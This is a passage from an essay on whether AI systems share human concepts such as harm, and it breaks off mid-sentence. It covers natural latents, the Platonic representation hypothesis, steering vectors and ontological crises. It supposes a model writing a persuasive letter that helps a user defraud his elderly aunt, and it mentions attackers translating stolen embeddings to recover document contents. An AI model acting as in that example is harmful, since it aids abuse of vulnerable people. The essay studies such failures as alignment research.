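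A developer who wants a model to avoid harm may not need to settle whether the model can suffer. The model needs states that track people's suffering, including suffering nobody has put into words, and those states have to influence what it does. The experiments on abstract words give the developer some reason to test this directly, because a model that accurately rates the emotional side of a word when asked may still fail to account for it unprompted.

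## Whether different learners arrive at the same concepts

A child learns about dogs partly by stroking them, and a language model learns about them from text. Both might still form the concept of a dog, because it helps almost any learner predict what happens around dogs. Developers have some reason to expect a model to share human concepts that the world makes useful to nearly every learner, but much less reason to expect it to share those whose usefulness depends mostly on the learner's own senses and needs.

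### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The best-known optimistic view comes from John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. His natural abstraction hypothesis combines three claims:

1. The world summarises well. A little information about one part of it captures nearly everything that matters to distant parts.
2. Many different learners find the same summaries.
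3. Many human concepts are among these summaries.

In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview, Wentworth says that abstraction is mostly about the structure of the world. A container of gas illustrates this. Each of the gas's many molecules has its own position and speed, but someone who wants to predict the gas at the far end from a sample at the near end can ignore almost all of these details and use the temperature. This would be true even if nobody had a concept of temperature. Wentworth treats it as a further claim that selection gives a system an internal organisation that reflects the world's structure.

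The first claim could be true and the second false if the world had many good summaries and different learners used different ones. The first two could also be true while the third was false for the concepts a developer cares about most. For example, every capable learner might have a concept of temperature, while only people have a concept of harm.

Babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, which is some evidence for the hypothesis. So few examples can rule out only a few of the word's possible meanings, so the baby must have narrowed them down beforehand. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) cites this as a sign that people's concepts largely converge. But babies have much the same brains, senses and needs as the adults who teach them, so their success is weak evidence about other kinds of learner.

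### Natural latents

Two theories can make all the same predictions but have very different internal structures, a problem associated with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Wentworth and Lorell ask when we can still translate one into the other. Their theorem is about latent variables, which are quantities a learner does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. The temperature of a gas is an example.

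Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two parts of the data and Λ a latent variable. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ). Once someone knows Λ, learning *X*₁ tells her nothing more about *X*₂.
- **Redundancy:** Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. Either part of the data is enough by itself to work out Λ.

Suppose that two learners, Alice and Bob, give the same probability to every combination of *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each explains the data with a latent variable that meets the mediation condition, but their latents may differ. By the theorem, Alice can be sure that Bob's latent determines hers, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

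To see why a natural latent is enough, suppose Alice's latent could still have either of two values once Bob's was known. By redundancy, either *X*₁ or *X*₂ alone would be enough to find out which value it had. Learning *X*₁ would then give new information about *X*₂, which contradicts the assumption that Bob's latent meets the mediation condition. So Bob's latent must determine the value of Alice's.

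The proof of necessity is also short. Bob can use *X*₁ itself as his latent, because someone who already knows *X*₁ learns nothing more about *X*₂ by hearing *X*₁ again. Alice's latent must follow from Bob's, so it must follow from *X*₁ alone. Bob could equally have chosen *X*₂, so her latent must also follow from *X*₂ alone. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent determines the other, so the two contain the same information, whatever names Alice and Bob give them.

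### A coin and two observers

Someone flips a coin 2,000 times. Its bias, the probability that it lands heads, could be anything from 0 to 1. Carol watches the first 1,000 flips (*X*₁) and Dan watches the rest (*X*₂).

Suppose the bias is 0.7, and Carol counts 712 heads while Dan counts 694. Each can estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so the redundancy condition roughly holds. Carol's count would help Dan predict his own only if he did not already know the bias, so the mediation condition holds exactly.

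Redundancy holds only approximately, because 1,000 flips can't reveal the bias to six decimal places. Rounding the bias to the nearest tenth makes it easier to recover but weakens mediation. If Dan knew only that the bias was "about 0.7", hearing that Carol had counted 740 heads would still lead him to expect a few more heads than he otherwise would. The theorem still applies when the conditions hold approximately. Bob's latent then leaves only limited uncertainty about Alice's, and more flips reduce it.

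Two other variables each fail one of the conditions:

| Variable | Mediation | Redundancy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The coin's bias | Holds | Roughly holds |
| Carol's complete list of flips | Holds | Fails, because Dan can't work it out |
| Whether Carol saw more heads or more tails | Fails | Roughly holds |

Carol's list trivially meets the mediation condition because it contains everything in her half of the data. But Dan can't tell from his own flips whether Carol's seventeenth flip landed heads.

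Dan can nearly always work out from his own flips which side came up more often for Carol. If all biases are equally likely, he and Carol will see the same majority for about 98% of coins. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that Dan has on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Carol's majority, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. But a majority of heads could come from a bias of 0.55 or 0.95. If Dan knew only that Carol had seen mostly heads, he could still learn a great deal about his own count from her exact count.

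Suppose Alice explains the flips by the coin's bias, while Bob has never thought about bias and explains them by the depth of a dent in the coin. If they make the same predictions, and the dent fully explains why the two batches of flips are alike, then the dent's depth determines the bias, at least approximately. But the bias need not determine everything in Bob's explanation, which might also include the dent's colour.

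### What the theorem leaves open

The assumption that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions is very demanding. If Bob suspects that someone swapped the coin after the first 1,000 flips, he will predict the second batch differently from Alice, and the theorem doesn't apply. They have to agree about the flips and how to divide them into *X*₁ and *X*₂, though they can disagree about the rest of the world. A person and a language model may not meet even this requirement, since a person predicts what she will see and hear and the model predicts tokens.

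There may also be no natural latent. Let *X*₁ be an assault victim's medical record and *X*₂ her statement to the police. Each might be enough to show that someone harmed her, so harm could meet the redundancy condition. But the documents would also agree about the broken wrist and the date. Knowing only that there was harm doesn't explain that agreement, so harm fails the mediation condition. A much more detailed latent might meet both conditions, but it would no longer be the concept of harm.

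When the theorem applies, it guarantees only that Bob's latent contains the information in Alice's. The function that extracts Alice's latent might be too complicated to find, and Bob might have no separate internal state for that latent. A developer would still need probes and interventions to tell whether a network has such a state and uses it.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest why learners might tend to form natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that meets the mediation condition, so it should suit a learner with limited capacity. It is also the largest variable that every part of the data reveals, so it should suit a learner that can't depend on any single input. These reasons to expect convergence are not part of the proof.

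### The Platonic representation hypothesis

A year earlier, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) had used measurements of real neural networks to argue that they are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality", even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of things outside. Photographs and sentences are like those shadows, and Huh and colleagues think larger networks get better at recovering the things that cast them.

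"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" offers three reasons why different networks might arrive at similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for networks to differ. A larger network is more likely to reach the best solution, if there is one. Networks also tend to settle on simple solutions, which narrows the range further.

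They also prove a result about an idealised world. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together. With enough training, the similarity such a network gives to observations *a* and *b* approaches

log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))]

plus a constant. For example, if dogs appear in 2% of moments, leads in 1%, and both together in 0.8%, then they occur together 40 times as often as they would by chance, and the network treats them as very similar. In the idealised world every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description, so pictures and descriptions occur together equally often, and a vision network and a language network learn the same similarities. In the real world one photograph can have many captions. Some information also exists in only one of the two forms. Huh and colleagues mention the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and the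 sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to put in a picture.

To test the idea, researchers took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model placed nearest to it and the ten other captions that a language model placed nearest to its caption, then counted how many of the ten neighbours matched. The score is the average share that matched, from 0 to 1. Language models that were better at predicting text generally had higher scores.

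But the highest score was only 0.16, meaning the two models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten, though this is about sixteen times what chance would produce. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a sign of major differences.

Huh and colleagues' strongest example may be colour. Earlier research had found that the distances between colours in language models are much like those people perceive. Huh and colleagues found a similar arrangement by counting how often colours occur together in photographs, so text and images can contain the same structure even for something as visual as colour.

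### The retests

Larger networks could get higher similarity scores just because of their size. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways this can happen. Some similarity measures rise with the number of activations in a layer, even when the data are unrelated. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks, which allow more comparisons, are more likely to get a high score by chance.

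To correct the score, they shuffled the captions so that most no longer belonged to their pictures, and repeated the whole analysis many times. Suppose the real score is 0.30 and 95% of the shuffled scores are below 0.25. The corrected score is then (0.30 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or about 0.07.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities among the items. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For a measure based on shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but that there is little evidence for convergence in the overall pattern. A correlation of 0.45 is still moderate, so "little evidence" may be slightly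 too strong.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also questioned the evidence from neighbours. Among only 1,024 pictures, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. With millions to choose from, a vision model might match a photograph of a car to one of a car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers increased the collection from 1,024 to 15 million items, the score for one pair of vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of image models and pairs of text models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

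The vision and language models still agreed when a fixed 1% of the collection counted as neighbours. They seem to agree about broad categories, such as cars and birds, but arrange the members of each category differently. Longer captions improved agreement, but only up to about 100–250 words, so missing detail in the captions doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

Koepke and colleagues also used 55 language models to check whether the 2024 trend had continued. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, newer models were less aligned with vision models than the trend predicted. On two measures closer to ordinary word prediction, the trend partly continued.

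*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argued that Gröger and colleagues had mixed up two questions. Nearest-neighbour measures are local and depend only on which items are related, while CKA is global and also depends on how strongly they are related. You and colleagues therefore used a global measure that compares only which items are linked. They joined all the items in each model into a single network with the smallest total length, known as a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that two models shared. More capable models shared more links, even after the correction for size. The trend flattened when the lengths of the links also had to match.

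However, a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that these made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared, so the new measure mostly repeats a local one. They also found that correcting the best match across layers can reverse a trend. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the trend in CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, and they argue that this can happen even when larger models really are more alike. The trend kept its direction when they compared fixed layers instead. They therefore regard global convergence as an open question.

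Shi and colleagues add that the fall to 0.008 is at least partly due to scale, because ten neighbours among millions of items are much closer together than ten among 1,024. This is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' explanation that matching neighbours in a larger collection requires finer agreement, which vision and language models don't show.

The fine detail may matter most to a developer. A model could place violence near poisoning and far from gardening, as people do, and still place a mild insult differently than they would.

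### Converging on what?

All of these measures could also give high scores to networks that learned the same proxy. For example, many classifiers might independently learn to detect snow instead of wolves, and their activations would match well. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out more generally that measures based on correlation cannot solve the disjunction problem, which Fodor illustrated with cows on dark nights. Still, agreement between networks makes it less likely that a state is an accident of one training run.

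*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks have become more alike but rejects the Platonic explanation. Huh and colleagues describe the shared reality as a probability distribution over events. A distribution is not a representation, so networks' representations can't literally converge to it. Huh and colleagues could reply that networks converge on a representation of the distribution. Their formula for similarity describes such a representation, but the formula strictly applies only to the idealised world.

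### Translating between models

If two text models arrange their representations in the same way, it should be possible to match the representations by that arrangement alone, much as one could match two unlabelled maps of the same coastline by shape. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed a method for doing this with embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent whole texts. They gave it embeddings of different texts from two models, with no matching pairs and no access to the models. It learned to turn one model's embeddings into close approximations of the other's, even when the models had different designs and training data.

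Translating one model's embeddings into another's is harder than finding a correlation between them, because the method has to discover which points correspond. An attacker who steals a database of embeddings could also translate them and learn sensitive facts about the original documents.

But the models in this experiment all learned from text. Other researchers have matched images and words without paired examples, but Koepke and colleagues point out that this work used small, simple sets of images. They doubt that the methods would work on ordinary collections, where images and text are arranged differently at a fine scale.

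### Brains

Macaque brains provide a more independent comparison because monkeys can't read captions. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) examined 162 vision models and measured how far each one's dimensions, the ways it distinguished objects, also appeared in the others. Models with more widely shared dimensions better predicted both human judgments and activity in a part of the macaque brain that helps recognise objects. Across models, the correlation between how widely dimensions were shared and how well the model predicted was 0.74 for the brain activity and 0.76 for human judgments.

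One explanation is that the shared dimensions reflect real structure in the visual world, which animals came to represent through evolution and AI systems through training. But macaques are primates with eyes much like ours, and the researchers used photographs of objects that people had chosen, so a comparison with bees would be a harder test of this explanation.

*The Platonic Brain* (2026) compared several models built to process electrical recordings from the scalp, using data from six people watching a television series. Models whose representations revealed more about the recorded signals were also more like one another. They were more like language models in their overall pattern of similarities, but there was no consistent link to vision models and no consistent trend in nearest neighbours. Gröger and colleagues had found nearly the opposite for vision and language models, where neighbours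 provided the stronger evidence. With only six viewers, it is too early to say why the results differ.

*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) describes a method for recovering a common space from different people's brain activity when they have not all seen the same things. Success would support the idea that people share a good deal of structure, but it would be weaker evidence that machines share it too, because people have similar brains and live in similar surroundings.

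### Bees, whales and weeds

Critics of universal convergence point out that the same things can be usefully classified in many ways. Grouping a whale with cows helps someone predict that it produces milk, while grouping it with sharks helps them predict its shape and how it swims. Neither classification makes the other wrong. Wentworth's first claim could therefore hold for several sets of summaries, each good for a different set of questions. In terms of the theorem, Alice and Bob could choose different parts of the world as *X*₁ and *X*₂ and never need each other's latents.

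The questions that matter depend partly on the learner. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from a German word for the world as a particular organism perceives it. Bees can see ultraviolet patterns on flowers but can't see red. A network trained to recognise dog breeds picks out different features from one trained to find tumours, and neither is a better model of the world overall. On this view, learners develop similar representations where their senses, surroundings and goals overlap.

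If all good learners approach one best representation, the differences between them should mostly be errors that shrink as learners improve. Bosch and colleagues argue that the known differences are too systematic to be mostly errors. Many vision networks rely on texture to recognise objects, while people rely more on overall shape. Better performance does not always make a network more like a brain, and networks usually fail to capture some of the brain activity that people share.

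Bosch and colleagues accept that some representations may be universal. A bat can detect a wall by echo and a mouse can do so with its whiskers, and both need to know that they can't pass through it. But many human concepts seem to depend on narrower interests. A weed is a plant growing where someone doesn't want it, so a learner with no interest in gardens or farms would have no obvious use for the concept.

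There is a good argument for convergence when the learner has to predict people. Gardeners pull up weeds, so representing which plants they count as weeds helps a system predict what they do or write, even if the system has no garden. Likewise, representing what people call harmful helps a system predict them, but the system might still not use that representation in its own decisions.

Scientific change provides another argument against convergence. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, and later chemists dropped the concept in favour of oxygen. A system with better theories than ours might drop some of our concepts in the same way. Wentworth and Lorell answer that if an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and a new one makes the same predictions and fully explains how those parts are related, then a natural latent from the old theory will follow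 from the latents of the new one. The concept of temperature, for example, survived the discovery of molecules. The guarantee does not apply to phlogiston, because chemists who used the concept wrongly predicted how much things would weigh after burning.

### Quantum fields

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, thinks a powerful system may reason with concepts very different from ours. Wentworth disagrees, largely because of the natural abstraction hypothesis.

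In an extreme thought experiment, an AI system predicts the world by simulating quantum fields. It doesn't need separate concepts of people, companies or harm, because the simulation predicts better than those concepts would. Its developers train it until it perfectly matches the moral judgments of a wise philosopher. But it might have learned to predict the sound waves in her room, or the contents of the computer that stores her answers. Either would match her judgments while she is there. After she leaves, the system will still use whatever it learned, which may have nothing to do with morality.

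No real system could simulate the world at this level of detail. Wentworth's side can therefore argue that limited memory and computation force a learner to use summaries, and that the good summaries are largely the ones people use. A system that predicts the philosopher's answers also has to extract her opinions from its model of the world, so it gets plenty of practice at translating into human terms. The other side can reply that practice on the training cases doesn't determine how the translation will work in new ones.

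The theorem about natural latents can't settle this disagreement. A complete simulation would contain *X*₁ and *X*₂, so it would determine every natural latent over them, including temperature. But the simulation might have no separate state for temperature that the developers could find or refer to in the system's instructions. The disagreement is about what a learner with limited resources will use, and only the informal arguments about capacity and reliability bear on that.

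The disagreement also matters more for some concepts than others. A concept of electrons depends mainly on the outside world, which people and AI systems share. A concept of harm seems to depend partly on what hurts people and what they care about, so a system could agree with us about all of physics and still count different things as harmful.

### Alien contents

Cappelen and Dever, who apply externalism to AI systems, argue that sophisticated AI systems may well have alien contents, which are contents that people do not, and perhaps cannot, express. If a state's content depends on its history and its connections to the world, and these are very different for an AI system than for us, there is little reason to expect its contents always to match ours.

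People could still translate some alien concepts into their own terms. Othello-GPT's "mine" and "yours" are easy to translate into black and white. The chess concepts that researchers have found in AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, are harder to translate but can still be partly taught. The most alien concepts would be those that no person could grasp, however long they studied. It is hard to see how researchers could recognise such a concept, because an internal state they can't interpret might represent something beyond human understanding or nothing at all.

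By the same externalist reasoning, a language model's states for ordinary words are less likely to have alien contents, because they developed from human writing and, often, human feedback, so human concepts shaped much of their history. Alien contents seem more likely in systems that learned by acting on their own, or in parts of a language model that training shaped for a task people don't perform.

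### Learning from the same people

Much of the evidence for convergence comes from models that learned from shared human sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had learned independently. Language models learn from overlapping collections of human writing. Vision models learn from photographs that people took of things they found interesting, and often from labels that people chose. Koepke and colleagues say that one would expect overlapping internet data to produce agreement about broad categories.

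The systems also have similar designs. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to build systems that think like people, and that available hardware favours certain kinds of network. Both could lead to human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

The study of 162 vision models provides a hint in the same direction. When a model was trained further so that its representations fit human behaviour, its dimensions also became more widely shared among models. This could be because people and networks both discovered the structure of the visual world, or because networks picked up human categories from human photographs and labels.

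To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train systems on data less shaped by human interests. For example, they could train one network on years of underwater sound and another on measurements of water temperature and currents, choosing the recording sites at random. If the networks developed matching internal states for storms, tides and whales, this would support Wentworth's second claim much better than another comparison of chatbots would. If those states also matched the categories people use, this would support his third claim.

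Developers of language models need only the narrower claim that models trained on human text share many of people's broad categories. This is fairly plausible even if learners in general do not arrive at the same concepts. The claim is less useful for the concept of harm, because models may have converged on what people tend to write about harm, including people's mistakes. It is also less reliable if developers later train a model mainly on the results of its own actions, because that training rewards whatever distinctions help the model succeed, whether or not people make them.

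## Conveying concepts between developers and AI systems

Developers can't rely on a model to arrive at their concept of harm by itself, so they try to convey it. They write instructions, collect examples and sometimes change the model's activations directly. People can also learn concepts from a system when it has learned a useful distinction that they lack.

### Concepts before values

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems need to share people's concepts before they can share people's values. In a case like one the paper uses, an adult and a young child agree to share some juice equally. The adult pours the same amount into a tall, thin glass and a short, wide one, and the child complains that the tall glass has more. They agree that equal shares are fair, but they can't agree that these shares are equal because the child doesn't yet have the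 adult's concept of volume.

People state their values using concepts. A rule against hitting pedestrians protects only the people a car's software recognises as pedestrians. Rane and colleagues mention a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. In their account, this happened because the system had no concept of people crossing there. Telling such a system that human life matters more than punctuality would not have helped.

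Rane and colleagues doubt that using the same words is enough to show that people and systems share concepts. They cite Quine's example of a linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit, an attached part of a rabbit or a rabbit at one moment, and everything the linguist observes fits all three. Human feedback has a similar weakness, because it rewards a model's behaviour and nobody knows exactly how this changes the underlying concepts. Rane and colleagues recommend linking words to images, sounds and touch, and building systems that clear up misunderstandings in conversation as people do.

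Teaching an AI system a concept first and the related values afterwards works well for volume but less well for harm. Someone who doesn't know what people care about can't tell which losses count as harm, so developers probably have to convey the concept and some of the values together. Understanding harm also isn't enough to make a system avoid it, since a poisoner needs to understand harm in order to cause it.

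### Describing a concept

The easiest way to convey a concept is to describe it. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, measured how much of a concept one language model can pass to another in words. Their test had three steps:

1. The sender, a language model, receives a description of a concept, such as "the joke ends with a surprise", and labels some texts yes or no.
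2. The receiver, another model, sees the labelled texts but not the description. It writes its own description of the rule behind the labels.
3. The sender applies both descriptions to new texts, and the researchers compare the two sets of labels.

They also searched for the best wording of each description, so that poor wording alone would not explain a failure. They tested 1,270 concepts from fields such as humour, creative writing and peer review on pairs drawn from 14 models with 1.2 to 73 billion weights. For each concept, they fitted a curve to see how the results improved with the models' general ability. They compared the results with how well the best three models conveyed simple rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark.

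| Result | Concepts | Typical content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reaches the benchmark | 321 | Local patterns, such as a set-up and punchline |
| Still improving with ability | 884 | The structure of a whole text, such as a consistent fictional world |
| Levels off below the benchmark | 65 | Identity and social groups, such as a community's in-jokes |

The 884 concepts in the middle row may never reach the benchmark, since their curves are still rising but could level off below it. The result for the 65 is firmer, because GPT-5.6, which is far more capable than any of the 14 models, also stayed below the benchmark on all 65 concepts. The grouping of individual concepts is less certain. When the researchers resampled their data, 163 concepts had less than a 60% chance of landing in the same group again.

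People often agree about concepts that models can't pass on in words, so those concepts aren't necessarily vague. Spangher and colleagues found earlier studies of human agreement on 37 of the 65, and people agreed moderately or strongly on 28 of those. For example, trained annotators largely agree about whom a dark joke targets. By contrast, people agreed poorly on just over half of the 679 other concepts that had such studies, including how funny a joke is.

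Success in this test can also reflect only weak agreement between the labels. In one check on 55 concepts, the labels from the receiver's description carried an average of 0.052 bits of information about the original labels. If half the texts had the property, this would correspond to agreement on about 63% of them, compared with 50% by guessing. A wrong rule can also score well if both models can state it. For example, a sender that labels hostile texts as harmful could convey hostility perfectly and get a high score, even though the intended concept was harm. However, descriptions with higher scores generally also produced labels closer to people's.

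The study did not cover safety instructions. But harm often depends on who is speaking to whom, as when friends trade insults that would be cruel from a stranger. This part of the concept of harm may be as hard to describe to a model as a community's in-jokes.

### Giving examples

People can often give examples of a concept they can't define, so Spangher and colleagues expected examples to help where descriptions failed. They added two positive and two negative examples to the definitions of 449 concepts. The two models that benefited, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-70B, gained an average of only 0.006 bits. Forty-two concepts improved by more than noise with Qwen and 43 with Llama, but only four improved with both, about the number expected by chance.

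The sender labeled these examples, so they could not add any information the sender didn't already have. A developer's examples can give a model new information. For instance, a case of blackmail labeled "harmful" does this if the model's concept of harm covers only physical injury.

How much a developer's examples convey depends on which ones she picks. Each example rules out the rules that get it wrong. A wrong rule that agrees with the right one on 90% of requests has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of fitting 50 random examples. But if a rule based on hostility disagrees with one based on harm on only one request in 1,000, it has a probability of 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%, of fitting all 50. A single polite question about how to poison a well would rule it out, so a few well-chosen examples can convey more than thousands of ordinary ones. But the developer can only choose examples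 to rule out the wrong rules she has thought of.

### Steering with an internal direction

A developer can also convey a concept without words by steering, or adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's activations while it runs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested this on 36 sets of two-option questions, with each set about one kind of behaviour. One set was about impatience, with questions such as whether the model would prefer $10 now or $100 in a week.

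Braun gave each question to Llama 2-7B-Chat twice, once followed by the impatient answer and once by the patient one. He subtracted the second set of activations from the first and averaged the differences over 250 questions. He then added this average to the model's activations on 500 new questions. Steering succeeded on a question if it raised the score of the impatient answer relative to the patient one.

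Steering worked on average, but it moved the answers to about a third of all questions in the wrong direction. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

A made-up example with two activations shows how this can happen. Suppose the differences between the paired answers for one behaviour are (4, 1) and (4, −1). Their average is (4, 0), which points in nearly the same direction as both. For another behaviour, the differences are (1, 4) and (1, −4). Their average is (1, 0), which is at a steep angle to both. Braun measured how closely the differences agree with their average by the cosine of the angle between them, which here is 0.97 for the first behaviour and 0.24 for the second. He found that steering was more reliable for behaviours with higher agreement.

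Braun also tried seven ways of writing the training questions. The resulting vectors often pointed in quite different directions, but no version was clearly better, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. This suggests that the failures come more from how the model represents a behaviour than from the questions. But Braun tested only one small model from 2023 and counted even a tiny shift in the wrong direction as a failure.

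Harm may be a difficult concept to steer with, because poisoning, theft and humiliation might each change the model's activations differently. A developer can check whether her examples change them in similar ways before she relies on the average change. But even a reliable steering vector only uses a distinction the model already makes, so steering can't give the model a concept it lacks.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this limit by building concepts into the model during training. Their software labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with about 33,000 concepts. The company Guide Labs then trained a model, Steerling-8B, to give each concept its own direction just before the output, where developers can strengthen or suppress it. The company reports that the model came within about 10% of the average performance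 of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. But because software applied the labels, the model learns the software's version of each concept. The model also has a separate channel for whatever the labels leave out, through which a distinction related to harm could still affect its answers.

### Why a model gets harm wrong

Suppose a user politely asks a model to help him convince his elderly aunt that she is losing her memory, so that she will sign her house over to him. The model writes him a warm, persuasive letter. The model's concept of harm might differ from the developer's and cover only physical injury. It might share the developer's concept but have a poor conception of harm, and wrongly believe that the aunt would be happier without the house. Or it might class the letter as harmful but decide whether to help on some other basis.

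| Question | Different concept | Poor conception | Concept not acted on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In a separate conversation, does the model call the plan harmful? | No | No | Yes |
| Does it do so after learning that the aunt would end up frightened and poor? | No, though it accepts the facts | Yes | It already did |
| Does it then refuse to help? | No | Yes | No |

The developer needs to know which of these is true because the remedies differ. More facts could correct a poor conception, but they won't help if the model already represents the plan as harmful and writes the letter anyway.

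In practice, a model may call the plan harmful only because people usually write that about such plans, so the developer should also intervene on the internal state behind its judgments of harm and check whether its refusals change.

A poor conception can also look like a different concept. Suppose the developer tells the model that people count fear and financial loss as harm. If the model accepts this and correctly classifies new cases of blackmail and fraud, it probably shares the developer's concept, as Burge's patient shared his doctor's. If it understands the correction but still counts only physical injury as harm, it probably has a different concept.

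People who know all the facts and speak the same language still argue about whether an offensive joke does any harm. If a model takes one side and its developer the other, the model's refusal to accept a correction is not good evidence that they have different concepts.

### Moral Twin Earth

The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a similar problem about moral words with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. People there use "good" and "right" much as we do, to praise, blame and decide what to do, but the words track different properties. Suppose our "right" tracks what benefits people most, while theirs tracks whether people keep to certain duties. A visitor from Earth says it would be right to break a promise to help a stranger, and her host says it would not.

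If a word refers to whatever property regulates its use, the visitor and her host do not actually disagree. She means that breaking the promise would benefit people most, he means that it would violate a duty, and both may be correct. This reasoning works for "water" on Putnam's Twin Earth, where two speakers would stop arguing once they learned that one meant H₂O and the other XYZ. But most people feel that the visitor and her host do disagree, and that learning which property regulates each speaker's use of the word would not end the argument. Horgan and Timmons conclude that causal links of this kind do not fix the meaning of moral words.

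A causal theorist can reply that the two disagree about what to do, even though their statements don't contradict each other. Two friends can disagree about where to have dinner without either saying anything false.

Suppose a model's word "harmful" tracks what human raters dislike, while the developer's tracks damage to people's interests. On a causal theory, the model makes no mistake when it calls an unpopular but harmless joke "harmful". The Moral Twin Earth thought experiment suggests that the model and the developer might still disagree, provided both use the word to decide what to refuse. If the model uses "harmful" only in conversation and refuses requests on some other basis, its word lacks the role that makes the speakers in that thought experiment seem to disagree.

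The concept of harm is partly empirical and partly moral. Causal theories handle the empirical questions well, such as whether a chemical damages the liver. But whether an offensive joke does the kind of damage that people ought to prevent is closer to the moral question that divides Earth from Moral Twin Earth.

### When the system's model of the world changes

A system can lose a concept that its developers conveyed successfully, because learning may change how it models the world. Peter de Blanc called one form of this problem an ontological crisis, which arises when a system's goal is defined in terms from its old model that the new model lacks.

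Suppose a system looks after a patient, and its model has two states: "well", which its goal values at 1, and "ill", which its goal values at 0. It then learns a better model with three states: healthy, infected without symptoms, and feverish. The goal gives no value for the infection without symptoms. De Blanc explored translating such goals by matching the states of the two models according to how they behave. The healthy state behaves like "well" and the feverish one like "ill". If the symptomless infection matches "well" to a degree of 0.8 and "ill" to a degree of 0.2, it gets a value of 0.8. A doctor who knew the infection could be fatal would treat it immediately. The translation preserves the patterns in the old model, but not the doctor's reasons for wanting the patient to be well.

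Wentworth's pointers problem arises from the gap between a person's model of the world and a system's. People care about things in their own model, many of which they never observe. A donor to flood victims wants the victims to have homes, even if the donor only ever sees a letter saying that they do. To give a system this goal, a developer has to make it refer to whatever in the system's model corresponds to the victims' homes. If the developer trains the system on letters and photographs, it may learn to produce those instead of homes.

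Some human concepts refer to nothing in the world, so a better model of the world won't give an AI system anything to match them to. For example, a person may want the spirits of his ancestors to be at peace. Somebody then has to decide what he would want if he knew the spirits did not exist. The theorem about natural latents is little help with the concept of harm, because harm probably isn't a natural latent.

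Deferring to people could help with both problems. A system whose goal refers to whatever people mean by "harm" can ask a doctor whether a silent infection counts. But the doctor may have no settled answer about a condition nobody has seen before.

Developers already face a mild version of the problem with current models. They fit a probe or steering vector to one set of weights. If they train the model further, the same direction may no longer pick out harm, so they have to test it again.

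### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Some of the best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's self-taught chess program. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that probes could read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, although the program had never seen a human game. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looked for concepts that human players lack.

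They started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it chooses and others that it rejects. The researchers looked for a direction **v** in the activations that could explain the choice. They found the **v** with the smallest total of absolute values for which

**v** · **z**⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻

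at every step, where **z**⁺ are the activations along the chosen line and **z**⁻ those along a rejected one. The inequality is reversed when the concept is something that AlphaZero is trying to avoid.

This method produced far too many candidates, so they used two filters:

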